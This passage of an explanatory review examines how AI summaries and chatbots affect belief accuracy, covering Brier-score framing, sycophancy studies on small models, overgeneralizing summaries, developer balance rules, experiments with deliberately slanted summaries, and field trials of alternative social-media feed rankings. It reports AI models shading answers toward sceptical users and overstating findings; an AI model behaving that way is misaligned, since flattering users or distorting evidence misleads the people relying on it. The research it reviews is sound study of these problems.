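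The Brier score puts the two errors on one scale. Suppose the evidence supports a claim at probability $p$, and a reader comes away from a summary believing it at probability $q$. Her expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Even a perfectly informed reader can't avoid the first term. The second is the penalty for having the wrong level of confidence. If the evidence supports a claim at 99% and a hedged summary leaves her 70% confident, the penalty is 0.08. It is 0.12 if the evidence supports a claim at 60% and a firm summary leaves her 95% confident. Neither error is obviously worse, so a study that only counts hedges can't show whether summaries do harm.

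### Sceptical users and small models

Language models are known to shade their answers towards what a user seems to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. If someone who doubts climate science asks about the climate, a sycophantic model might offer false balance instead of stating the scientific finding. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small, downloadable models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

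The test collected 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's accompanying remarks, which were neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The worried remarks helped check whether the models reacted to scepticism in particular or to any strong feeling.

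None of the models showed false balance in a single reply. On climate, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's rate rose by about half as much, while its tone softened. Mistral's rate hardly changed. Worried remarks had almost no effect on any of the models. A judge who compared pairs of Llama's replies rated the one to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of cases, against the 50% expected if scepticism made no difference.

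Llama was less firm about vaccines. Cheon combined hedging, false balance and assertion into one index, in which higher numbers mean a weaker defence of the consensus. Each step up in the user's scepticism lowered the index by 0.046 for climate, but the published figures imply that it barely changed the index for vaccines, raising it by 0.005. When the user presented a myth, scepticism weakened Llama's rebuttal if the myth was about vaccines but strengthened it if the myth was about climate. Cheon considers the vaccine result the most consequential because vaccines are the most safety-critical of the three subjects. But the result comes from one model and a count of phrases, and a reply can correct a myth plainly without using any of those phrases.

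The results differed in longer conversations. Cheon had the user grow more sceptical about climate change over five turns, ending in an explicit conspiracy theory. Llama's average firmness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen weakened most overall, by 0.22, and Mistral became firmer by 0.17. Someone who keeps arguing with a chatbot may therefore get a different answer from someone who asks once.

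Cheon also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell sceptical prompts from neutral ones. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's position stayed stable partly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism. If so, that stability is a poor reason to trust the model. The published intervals imply only about 50 examples per model, so the difference between the models is clearer than its exact size.

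These models are far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, and they answered without searching the web. The study shows that a sceptical user doesn't always push a model into false balance, but it can't show how often current chatbots give in to such pressure.

### Fewer tentative words

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the opposite worry. The researchers sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems. They compared Google's AI Overviews, the summaries on its results pages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both with and without web search. They also collected ordinary Google results and answers from Perplexity, another AI search service.

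| | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Words expressing certainty, such as "always" | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Tentative words per answer, roughly | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The share of tentative words was 40% lower when GPT-4o-mini searched the web, and 60% lower in AI Overviews. The share of words expressing certainty also fell, but by less. The last row of the table, which multiplies average length by the share of tentative words, suggests that the 40% drop mostly reflects longer answers. GPT-4o-mini still used about two tentative words per answer with search, while AI Overviews contained fewer per answer.

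An answer with fewer hedges isn't necessarily more or less accurate. Many people search for a date or a name, and a "perhaps" in the answer would only confuse them. Firmer wording may also be justified when a model has just looked something up rather than relied on memory. Huang and colleagues argue that the summaries are more assertive than their sources warrant, but they compared hedging across different AI answers, not between the answers and their sources. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

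Their stronger evidence concerns which sources shape a summary. They broke summaries into single factual statements and used a program to estimate how well each cited page supported them. Pages that used words of certainty and explanation, such as "definitely" and "because", contributed more than other pages. On a settled question, a summary could therefore draw equally on pages that confidently state the finding and pages that confidently deny it, and less on a careful review full of qualifications.

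The systems also relied on different sites. Huang and colleagues compared each system's 100 most-cited sites, measuring overlap as the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on either. Overlap with ordinary Google results was 25% for GPT-4o-mini with search (about 40 shared sites) and 68% for AI Overviews (about 81). AI Overviews cited social media and forums fairly often but used little of their content, so a list of sources can look more varied than the text it supports.

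Readers seldom check the sources of an AI summary, so for most of them its wording is the only evidence they see. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study that found people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI Overview appeared, and clicked on a source inside the overview in only 1% of visits. They also cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, which found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements.

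### From one study to a general rule

A summary can overstate a finding without using words that express certainty. "The drug reduced pain in 60 patients" describes one trial, while "the drug reduces pain" sounds like a fact about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by 10 models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out the numbers and referred to a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation.

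The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, contained a broad conclusion.

| Text | With a plain request | When asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made four of these five models worse. A reader who adds "be accurate" to a request might therefore get a broader claim and trust it more. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, although Claude models stayed close to the originals throughout. Setting the models to produce less random text cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but people using ordinary chatbots usually can't change that setting.

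Not every summarizer shares this bias. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries written by experts for a journal that digests research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

The test measures faithfulness to one text, but a faithful summary can still mislead. "Smoking causes cancer" is a broad, present-tense claim with no numbers, and it is the right way to state that finding. Broad wording does harm when it presents one uncertain result as a general truth. This can make an open question seem settled, but it can also cast doubt on a settled one. If a single study finds by chance that a vaccine has no benefit, and a summary reports that "the vaccine does not prevent infection", the chance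 result looks like a refutation. A reader who sees several such summaries, all confidently worded and some contradicting others, might reasonably conclude that scientists don't know.

The harm the wording does also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". They warn that differences in interpretation can lead to overgeneralization.

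### Questions that physicists have not answered

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, included open and settled questions in one test. They asked about the fine-structure constant, a number in physics that nobody can derive from a deeper theory, and about gravitational waves, whose existence theory and experiment have firmly established. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten.

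The standard version of ChatGPT 5.1 mostly scored between 6 and 10. When asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, it answered that physicists don't yet know, but a deeper theory would probably explain it. One physicist scored this answer 10 and the other scored it 6, which suggests that experts can disagree about how tentative an answer to an open question should be.

The researchers then configured a version of the chatbot to rely on papers from the fringes of physics, and it scored close to zero. It answered the open question firmly, saying that the constant can be derived. On the settled question, it accepted that gravitational waves exist but denied that they are ripples in spacetime. Changing the sources therefore produced both errors, in answers that the researchers think would convince a non-specialist.

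The fringe version shows what someone could do on purpose, but it provides little evidence about ordinary use. Collins and colleagues suggest that standard chatbots usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates online writing about them. If so, a chatbot should do well on settled questions that experts write about often, and worse on narrow ones where a few enthusiasts have written most of the pages.

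The standard models also had limits. The researchers asked a panel of them to write up a supposed discovery involving a neutron star of 10 solar masses, which is several times heavier than such a star can be, and only one or two flagged the error. A model may therefore answer a question fluently without correcting a false assumption in it.

### Developers' rules on balance

The developers of the largest chatbots have published rules that bear on both errors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and to offer multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic's page on political even-handedness has the same rule. Taken literally, the rule calls for several views on whether to tax carbon but not on whether humans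 are warming the planet.

Many settled questions are also political, however, and under Claude's constitution, it should lean towards balanced information on political questions. Claude must work out which part of a question is factual and which part is about values. Treating a factual question as political creates false balance, while presenting an agreed answer where people disagree about values or the evidence is weak makes an open question look settled. Claude should also give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and a business that builds on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for example to help students practise debating.

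OpenAI's rules for its models are called the Model Spec. In an announcement summarizing them, OpenAI says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and default to objectivity, and that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the rules that users can change. An objective answer about vaccines and autism would state that there is no link, but a user who asks for the other side as an exercise could still get a persuasive page arguing that there is one.

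Governments also have an interest in what counts as balanced. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). The order's wording would support a firm answer on a settled question, but a company that wants government contracts might still find it safer to hedge when officials dispute the science. The CDC's changed page on vaccines and autism creates a similar problem for any system that treats government websites as reliable.

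Published rules show only what developers intend. Running a test like Cheon's on the models people now use would show whether those models follow the rules after five turns with an insistent sceptic.

### How far a summary moves its readers

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 experiment in which 2,004 Americans saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to slant towards either the benefits or the harms. The summaries drew only on those twelve results.

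Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Those who saw a favourable summary rated it 0.38 points higher than those who saw no summary, and those who saw an unfavourable one rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so two people who read the same twelve results under opposite summaries would differ by about half a standard deviation on average.

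Unfavourable summaries also reduced people's intention to consume the product and changed their support for restricting it, while favourable ones had no significant effect on either. Unfavourable summaries changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. People who generally trusted AI tended to change their attitudes more, and favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

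The experiment shows that a slanted summary can outweigh a balanced page. It doesn't show that real summaries have this effect, because search engines don't normally prompt their models for one-sided answers. The researchers also measured attitudes straight after a single reading, and participants couldn't click on the results.

The average effect also cannot show whether readers became more accurate. Health agencies warn that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, so a page with four results for it and four against is arguably false balance. On that topic, a summary stressing the harms would have moved people towards the evidence. A firm summary could therefore undo some of the damage that a balanced list of links does on a settled question.

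A summary may also change people's opinions when every statement in it is true. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read about two events in American history, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read text from Wikipedia and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, with answers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

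| What people read | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, with no political slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, with a liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, with a conservative slant | 3.36 |

The summaries generated without a requested slant moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia. This is a difference between two sources, and Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral either. The conservative version mainly influenced readers who were already conservative. The summaries influenced readers through what they emphasized, much as the propagandist described earlier did by selecting true studies.

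Karell deliberately chose obscure events. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), he called the effects modest and said he would probably have found none for the September 11 attacks, because people already have strong views about them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Biased AI search answers strongly affected people's views of it and a flattering tone had a smaller effect, but both had less effect on people who already knew about the method.

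On this evidence, a summary is unlikely to change many people's minds about whether humans are warming the planet, because most have heard the arguments for years. It might have more effect on how much they think climate scientists agree, which most Americans misjudge. A summary could correct that mistake by stating the actual level of agreement, or make it worse by reporting "a debate among scientists".

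### Better comments, and fewer of them

Social media platforms can also place summaries above their own discussions. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, tested this in two experiments on simulated platforms. The summaries improved the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. They also reduced engagement with the threads, and users' comments became closer in meaning to the summary.

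The loss of engagement matters to a platform that depends on advertising. If a summary shortens the average visit by 10%, the platform needs about 11% more visits to sell the same number of advertisements. Better comments might bring people back often enough to make up for this, but a platform that judges the feature by a short test of time spent would see only the loss. It might then drop the summaries or keep them off the busiest arguments, where they could do the most good.

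This fits the view that platforms gain by delaying answers, because a reader who gets the gist at the top has less reason to scroll. But it isn't direct evidence, because summaries might also reduce engagement by making people feel that someone has already made their point.

AI that helps people write seems to have the opposite effect on activity. In an experiment on a purpose-built discussion platform, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) found that AI tools such as suggested comments led more people to take part and increased how much they wrote, but risked making the discussion seem worse to others. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that posts written with AI got more reactions and comments than other posts by the same people. A platform that optimizes only for engagement would therefore have more reason to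 offer a tool that adds to an argument than one that summarizes it.

A platform may not be the only one deciding whether people get an answer, though. In the models of delay, withholding an answer becomes unprofitable when a rival source offers one. A chatbot that answers at once is such a source, but it helps only people who ask it.

A summary of a thread also reports what users think, which can differ from what the evidence shows. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) describes a 144-person experiment comparing written summaries of discussions with displays of the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed. If moderates stay quiet, even an accurate percentage of commenters misrepresents public opinion, and it doesn't measure expert opinion at all. On a settled question, a platform could instead show the share of experts who accept the finding.

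### Arguing with a chatbot

A conversation can respond to the reasons a particular person gives, which a summary can't. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known test of such conversations in *Science*. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

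Someone who was 80% sure of a false theory would be 64% sure after a fall of that size. Her Brier score would improve from 0.64 to 0.41, although she would still think the theory was more likely true than not. Moving towards the middle would make her more accurate, but a measure that treated all uncertainty about settled questions as harm would count the change as damage.

The result shows that some firm beliefs about factual questions can change when a model addresses a person's own evidence. It applies to people who agree to the conversation, and the model had instructions to argue against the theory. A chatbot relying on fringe sources, like the one Collins and colleagues configured, might strengthen a false belief in the same way.

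Moderation isn't always an improvement either. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on contentious US policies. An AI that prompted people to set out the arguments for their position made extreme views on a gun regulation more moderate. That policy question has no correct answer, so a moderate view may be as good as any. If the same method reduced someone's confidence that vaccines don't cause autism from 95% to 75%, it would worsen their Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.06.

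### If most people read similar answers

Feeds show different people different posts, whereas a popular chatbot could give millions of people much the same answer. That shared answer could help a great deal when the public is divided. In the earlier example of a divided public, the average Brier score on a true claim was 0.41. If a firm, correct summary led everyone to believe the claim at 95%, the score would fall to 0.0025. Even a needlessly hedged summary that left everyone at 70% would lower it to 0.09. On a question like this, a hedged answer that everyone accepts would do more good than a firm one that only half the public trusts.

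When everyone relies on the same source, the risk is that they will all be wrong about the same questions. Suppose nine sources each answer 90% of questions correctly, their errors are independent, and readers divide evenly among them. On average, 10% of readers are wrong about each question, but a majority of the sources are wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand. If everyone instead reads a single source that is also right 90% of the time, the average reader is wrong just as often, but on one question in ten every reader is wrong and none has read anything that would reveal the mistake.

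Shared errors are less likely on questions where mainstream evidence is plentiful, and a bigger risk on open questions. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that on open questions, models will spread majority accounts far more often than minority ones, because they predict text according to how frequently it occurs. The article also warns that this could get worse as new models learn from text that older ones wrote. Favouring the majority account is an advantage when the question is whether vaccines cause autism, but it could hide a minority estimate of how much the planet will warm that later turns out to be right.

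People may also pick up a model's errors by using it repeatedly. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased AI systems. If people then write online about what they have learned, later models may treat it as further evidence.

It isn't clear that people read similar answers yet. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Google showed an AI Overview for only 58% of queries. They also cite a study in which AI Overviews disagreed with Google's featured snippets (extracts from web pages) on a third of questions about pregnancy and baby care. Systems also differ in which sites they cite, but this is weaker evidence, because two answers can cite different sites and still agree that humans are warming the planet.

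### Measuring both errors together

To compare the two worries, researchers could ask a panel of experts how strongly the evidence supports each of a list of claims, ranging from settled to wide open. They would then ask current chatbots and search engines about the claims, posing both as a neutral user and as an increasingly insistent sceptic. Readers of the answers would rate how likely each claim is to be true. If $p$ is the experts' rating of a claim and $q$ is the readers', the average of $(q-p)^2$ would show how much each system misleads its readers, and the sign of $q-p$ would show whether the error comes from hedging or overstatement.

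Counting words in a summary can't replace testing how readers understand it. Some people may take "likely" to mean almost certain and others to mean little better than a guess, so a summary that a scientist would read correctly may mislead someone else.

A second experiment would run for several months on a real search engine, with some users seeing the normal summaries and others only the links. If summaries shift beliefs by 0.25 standard deviations, as much as the slanted summaries shifted attitudes, the experiment would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect is closer to the 0.14 found for GPT-4o's history summaries, it would need about 800 per group. Asking participants again a month after the summaries stop would show whether they had learned the answer or only repeated what was on the screen.

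To study shared belief, the researchers would also have to vary how many people in a community read the same answer. They could give everyone in some towns the same AI system and divide people in other towns among several systems. If a common answer helps on settled questions and hurts on open ones, people in the single-system towns should agree more on both kinds of question but be more accurate only on the settled ones.

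## Field tests of feeds ranked for other goals

A platform that stops ranking posts by engagement could rank them for another goal, such as calmer arguments or a truer picture of what other users think, instead of returning to a chronological feed. Researchers ran two large trials of such feeds around the 2024 US presidential election. One slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, and the other changed how accurately people judged the attitudes of fellow users. Neither trial showed that people knew more about the world, though researchers measured this in only one of them.

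### Five replacement rankings

For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms and chose three with the help of expert judges. They added two more that used tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the trial.

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first few dozen posts the platform had picked to the researchers' server, which reordered them or replaced some. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so any delay affected everyone equally.

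The first ranker, Uprank Bridging, reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared outlook, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostile qualities:

$$S = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Here $B$ is the average of the six scores, $P$ covers fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and $T$ covers insults, threats and other toxic language. Suppose one post has $B = 0.6$, $P = 0.5$ and $T = 0.3$, and another has $B = 0.5$, $P = 0.1$ and $T = 0.1$. The first ranker places the first post higher. The second ranker scores them 0.2 and 0.4, so it places the second post higher.

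The remaining three rankers brought in new posts:

- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties. A language model predicted, from 1 to 5, how valuable and interesting an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and a post needed at least a 3 from both.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
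- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, on topics the user had been seeing, up to 15% of the feed.

None of these rankers checks whether a claim is true, although Add News favours outlets with a good record. A compassionate personal story about falling ill after a vaccination could score well on Uprank Bridging. Diverse Approval would reject a statement that humans are warming the planet if the model predicted that the average Republican would rate it a 2.

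### A small fall in hostility

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. That is enough to move someone in the middle of the range past about one participant in a hundred. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5. Taken alone, this change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of the overall fall in polarization came from people warming to the other party, and the rest from people cooling towards their own.

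All five estimates showed less polarization, but only two were statistically significant individually. Add News lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic by 0.042, and Uprank Bridging alone by 0.015. The trial was too small to distinguish the effects of the two bridging rankers, so it can't establish whether the penalties for hostile posts accounted for most of the reduction.

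Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something "bad for the world" in the past two weeks. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news is often depressing, people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and the new posts came from accounts users hadn't chosen to follow.

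The evidence for worse experiences is statistically stronger than the evidence for less hostility. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes a chance finding more likely. If the rankers had no effect on polarization, a result this large would still occur about 2% of the time. A strict correction for ten outcomes requires that figure to be no higher than 0.5%, a threshold the experience result meets and the polarization result doesn't.

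The rankers had no detectable effect on news knowledge. In each survey, participants marked five recent political headlines as true, false or unsure. The researchers had altered some of the headlines to make them false. In one of these, a court had cleared Google of being an illegal monopoly. The pooled estimate was a fall of 0.024 standard deviations, with an interval that rules out a gain of more than about 0.07. Add News was meant to increase knowledge, but its estimate was a fall of 0.089, with an interval that rules out a gain of more than 0.04.

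Participants who weren't Democrats did 0.147 standard deviations worse on the headlines under the new rankings, while Democrats showed no significant change. This is one of many subgroup estimates, so it may be due to chance, but a platform planning to use these rankers should check whether it holds up.

### Who took part

The trial's 9,386 participants are those who kept the extension for at least a week, out of 17,095 who installed it. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People dropped out of the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the dropouts probably didn't create the differences between the groups, but they make it harder to know whether the results apply to other people. The researchers screened about 255,000 people to find participants, and those who stayed had let the researchers record and rearrange their feeds for a promised $10 and the chance of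 a prize. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The extension also covered only part of participants' social media use. It worked on computers but not phones, so the researchers accepted only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. About half the participants reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day, but the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes of active use on the three platforms.

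The extension ran for about six months, until February 2025, but three of the rankers didn't start until October. The final survey therefore measured people's feelings after three to four months. That is still much longer than the ten-day study on X that moved hostile posts up or down.

### Counting accounts instead of posts

In the second trial, published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tried to make feeds more representative. They recruited about 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used the open social network Bluesky. For eight weeks around the election, each participant had an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a new feed that the researchers called "diversified extremity".

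A few accounts write much of the most extreme material. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the new feed responded by reducing the visibility of the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies most, without judging what they wrote. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 accounts out of 100 post ten times a day and 40% of their posts are toxic, while the other 95 post once a day and 2% of theirs are. In a chronological feed, 15% of posts would be toxic. That would rise to 21% if engagement ranking showed the busy accounts' posts twice as often. If the feed gave every account equal space, the figure would be 4%.

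The example also shows why a chronological feed isn't neutral. DiResta and Kramer (2026) point out in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that such a feed gives the most visibility to the people who post most often.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the feed differently, saying it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, some of the reduction in toxicity came directly from that adjustment, and the trial can't show how much came from representativeness.

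About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic and nearly a quarter were political. Northwestern University reported that engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The new feed showed people less toxic content and less outrage than the engagement-ranked feed did.

Brady's team also asked participants every week what they thought other users felt and approved of. People with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. They also underestimated their network's tolerance of toxic posts, Kellogg Insight reports. The researchers had expected them to overestimate it, since they saw more toxic language. Brady attributes the result to the angry replies that toxic posts attract, which readers take as a sign that the community disapproves.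 People with the new feed judged their network's tolerance more accurately.

The two summaries differ on the direction of that mistake. Northwestern University's article quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which would mean they thought others accepted toxicity more than they did. But the researchers had predicted that mistake, and the same article calls the result unexpected. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with the result being unexpected and with Brady's explanation.

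Engagement ranking didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, though earlier laboratory work had suggested that it might. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, in which engagement-based ranking made participants overestimate how normal moralizing and emotional political posts were. This was linked to a greater intention to write such posts. Either people don't act on that intention, or eight weeks is too short for the effect to show.

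### Feelings, perceptions and facts

Most of the Challenge's rankers aimed to improve how people felt about the other party, while the Bluesky feed aimed to show them more accurately what other people thought. These goals can conflict, because a feed that hides most angry arguments may leave people calmer but wrong about how angry others are. In the same laboratory studies, a bridging feed reduced moralizing and emotional content so much that participants underestimated how common some of it was.

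The Challenge tested one perception of other people by asking participants how far they thought the other party's supporters would justify political violence. The rankers had no significant effect on their answers. The estimate for Challenging Stereotypes, a ranker built to correct false ideas about opponents, was in the wrong direction.

Neither trial shows how these rankings would affect beliefs about settled questions. The five headlines from the past two weeks test whether someone follows the news, and a person who misses all five can still know that vaccines don't cause autism. The Bluesky results are closer to perceived consensus, but they concern what other users think is acceptable rather than what experts think is true.

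A feed that perfectly represented its users' views could still mislead them about what experts believe. If 15% of a network's users reject a finding that 3% of scientists reject, a representative feed would show five times as much disagreement as exists among the scientists.

Giving accounts equal space also can't represent people who never post. In the earlier example of silent moderates, readers would greatly overestimate how many people rejected a scientific finding, even though everyone who posted counted only once. Calmer feeds might encourage moderates to post, as Brady hopes, but the trial found no significant change in how much people posted.

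### The cost in attention

The Challenge's full title refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", but its main engagement results were mixed. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The percentages are relative to the time participants spent on each platform on their computers.

The researchers present these figures as averages for all five rankers, but the figures probably describe only the two bridging rankers, because they match the supplement's estimates for those two almost to the last digit. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people who are at the same stage of the trial on the same date. The control group's start date was in September, the same as the bridging rankers', so the three rankers that started in October had few controls at the same stage to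 be compared with. The separate estimates in the table below avoid this problem because the researchers reset the control group's start date for each ranker.

| Ranker | Affective polarization, in standard deviations | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
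| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

A simple average of the five rankers gives an increase of 0.13 minutes on X, less than half the published figure. The effect on X depends heavily on the ranker. Diverse Approval cut time there by about 17% and was the only ranker that significantly reduced total time across the three platforms.

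Nobody knows why time spent rose on X and fell elsewhere, as Stray acknowledges in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the results. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had shown its users so much infuriating content that a calmer feed came as a relief. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Diverse Approval had the opposite effect.

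Other experiments have found clearer drops in engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, report that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube reduced the time people spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. People spent some of that time on other social media platforms instead. A companion survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold attention partly by making people curious. The field experiment was small, with 742 users over six weeks in the summer of 2022, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025).

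*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For some of them, the experiment replaced the ranked feed with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because people who liked such posts used the platform less. When those people came across toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before. The experiment probably overstates how much a better-designed alternative would reduce use of the platform, because a random feed ignores everything a user likes.

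Chronological feeds also reduced use in the Meta experiments, and Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranking increased engagement. However, participants in the Bluesky trial said they enjoyed the platform more after the election with the new feed than with the engagement-ranked one. Brady argues that the supposed trade-off between divisive content and a successful platform "may be overstated", but people can enjoy a platform more without spending more time on it.

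The Challenge may also understate how much of its audience a platform would lose if it chose posts from everything available with no regard for engagement. The two bridging rankers only reordered posts that each platform had already chosen, largely for how engaging they were.

### If a whole platform switched

Stray expects the benefits to grow if a platform adopts one of these rankings for everyone, for three reasons. The ranking would cover phones as well as computers. People who became less hostile would share less hostile material with their friends. And people who post for a living would adapt to what the new ranking rewards.

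The first reason allows a rough upper limit on the effect. Every participant reported that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of use that the extension reached, reaching all of it would increase the drop in polarization from 0.027 to at most 0.027 / 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations, which is still small.

Evidence for the second reason is mixed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones, which would spread the benefit to others. In the Bluesky trial, changing people's feeds didn't change their own posting. If each person's feelings also shifted by a fifth of the average shift among their friends, the upper limit would rise from 0.09 to 0.09 / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.11.

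The effect on professional posters could be the largest, but these trials couldn't measure it, for the reason Clementson gives about experiments on individual users. That effect might not be beneficial, because posters would adapt to whatever the formula measures. If a ranker rewards personal stories and compassion, people selling a false cure can put both in their posts. A platform-wide change might also drive the platform's most hostile users to a rival, which would improve the platform's averages without making anyone less hostile.

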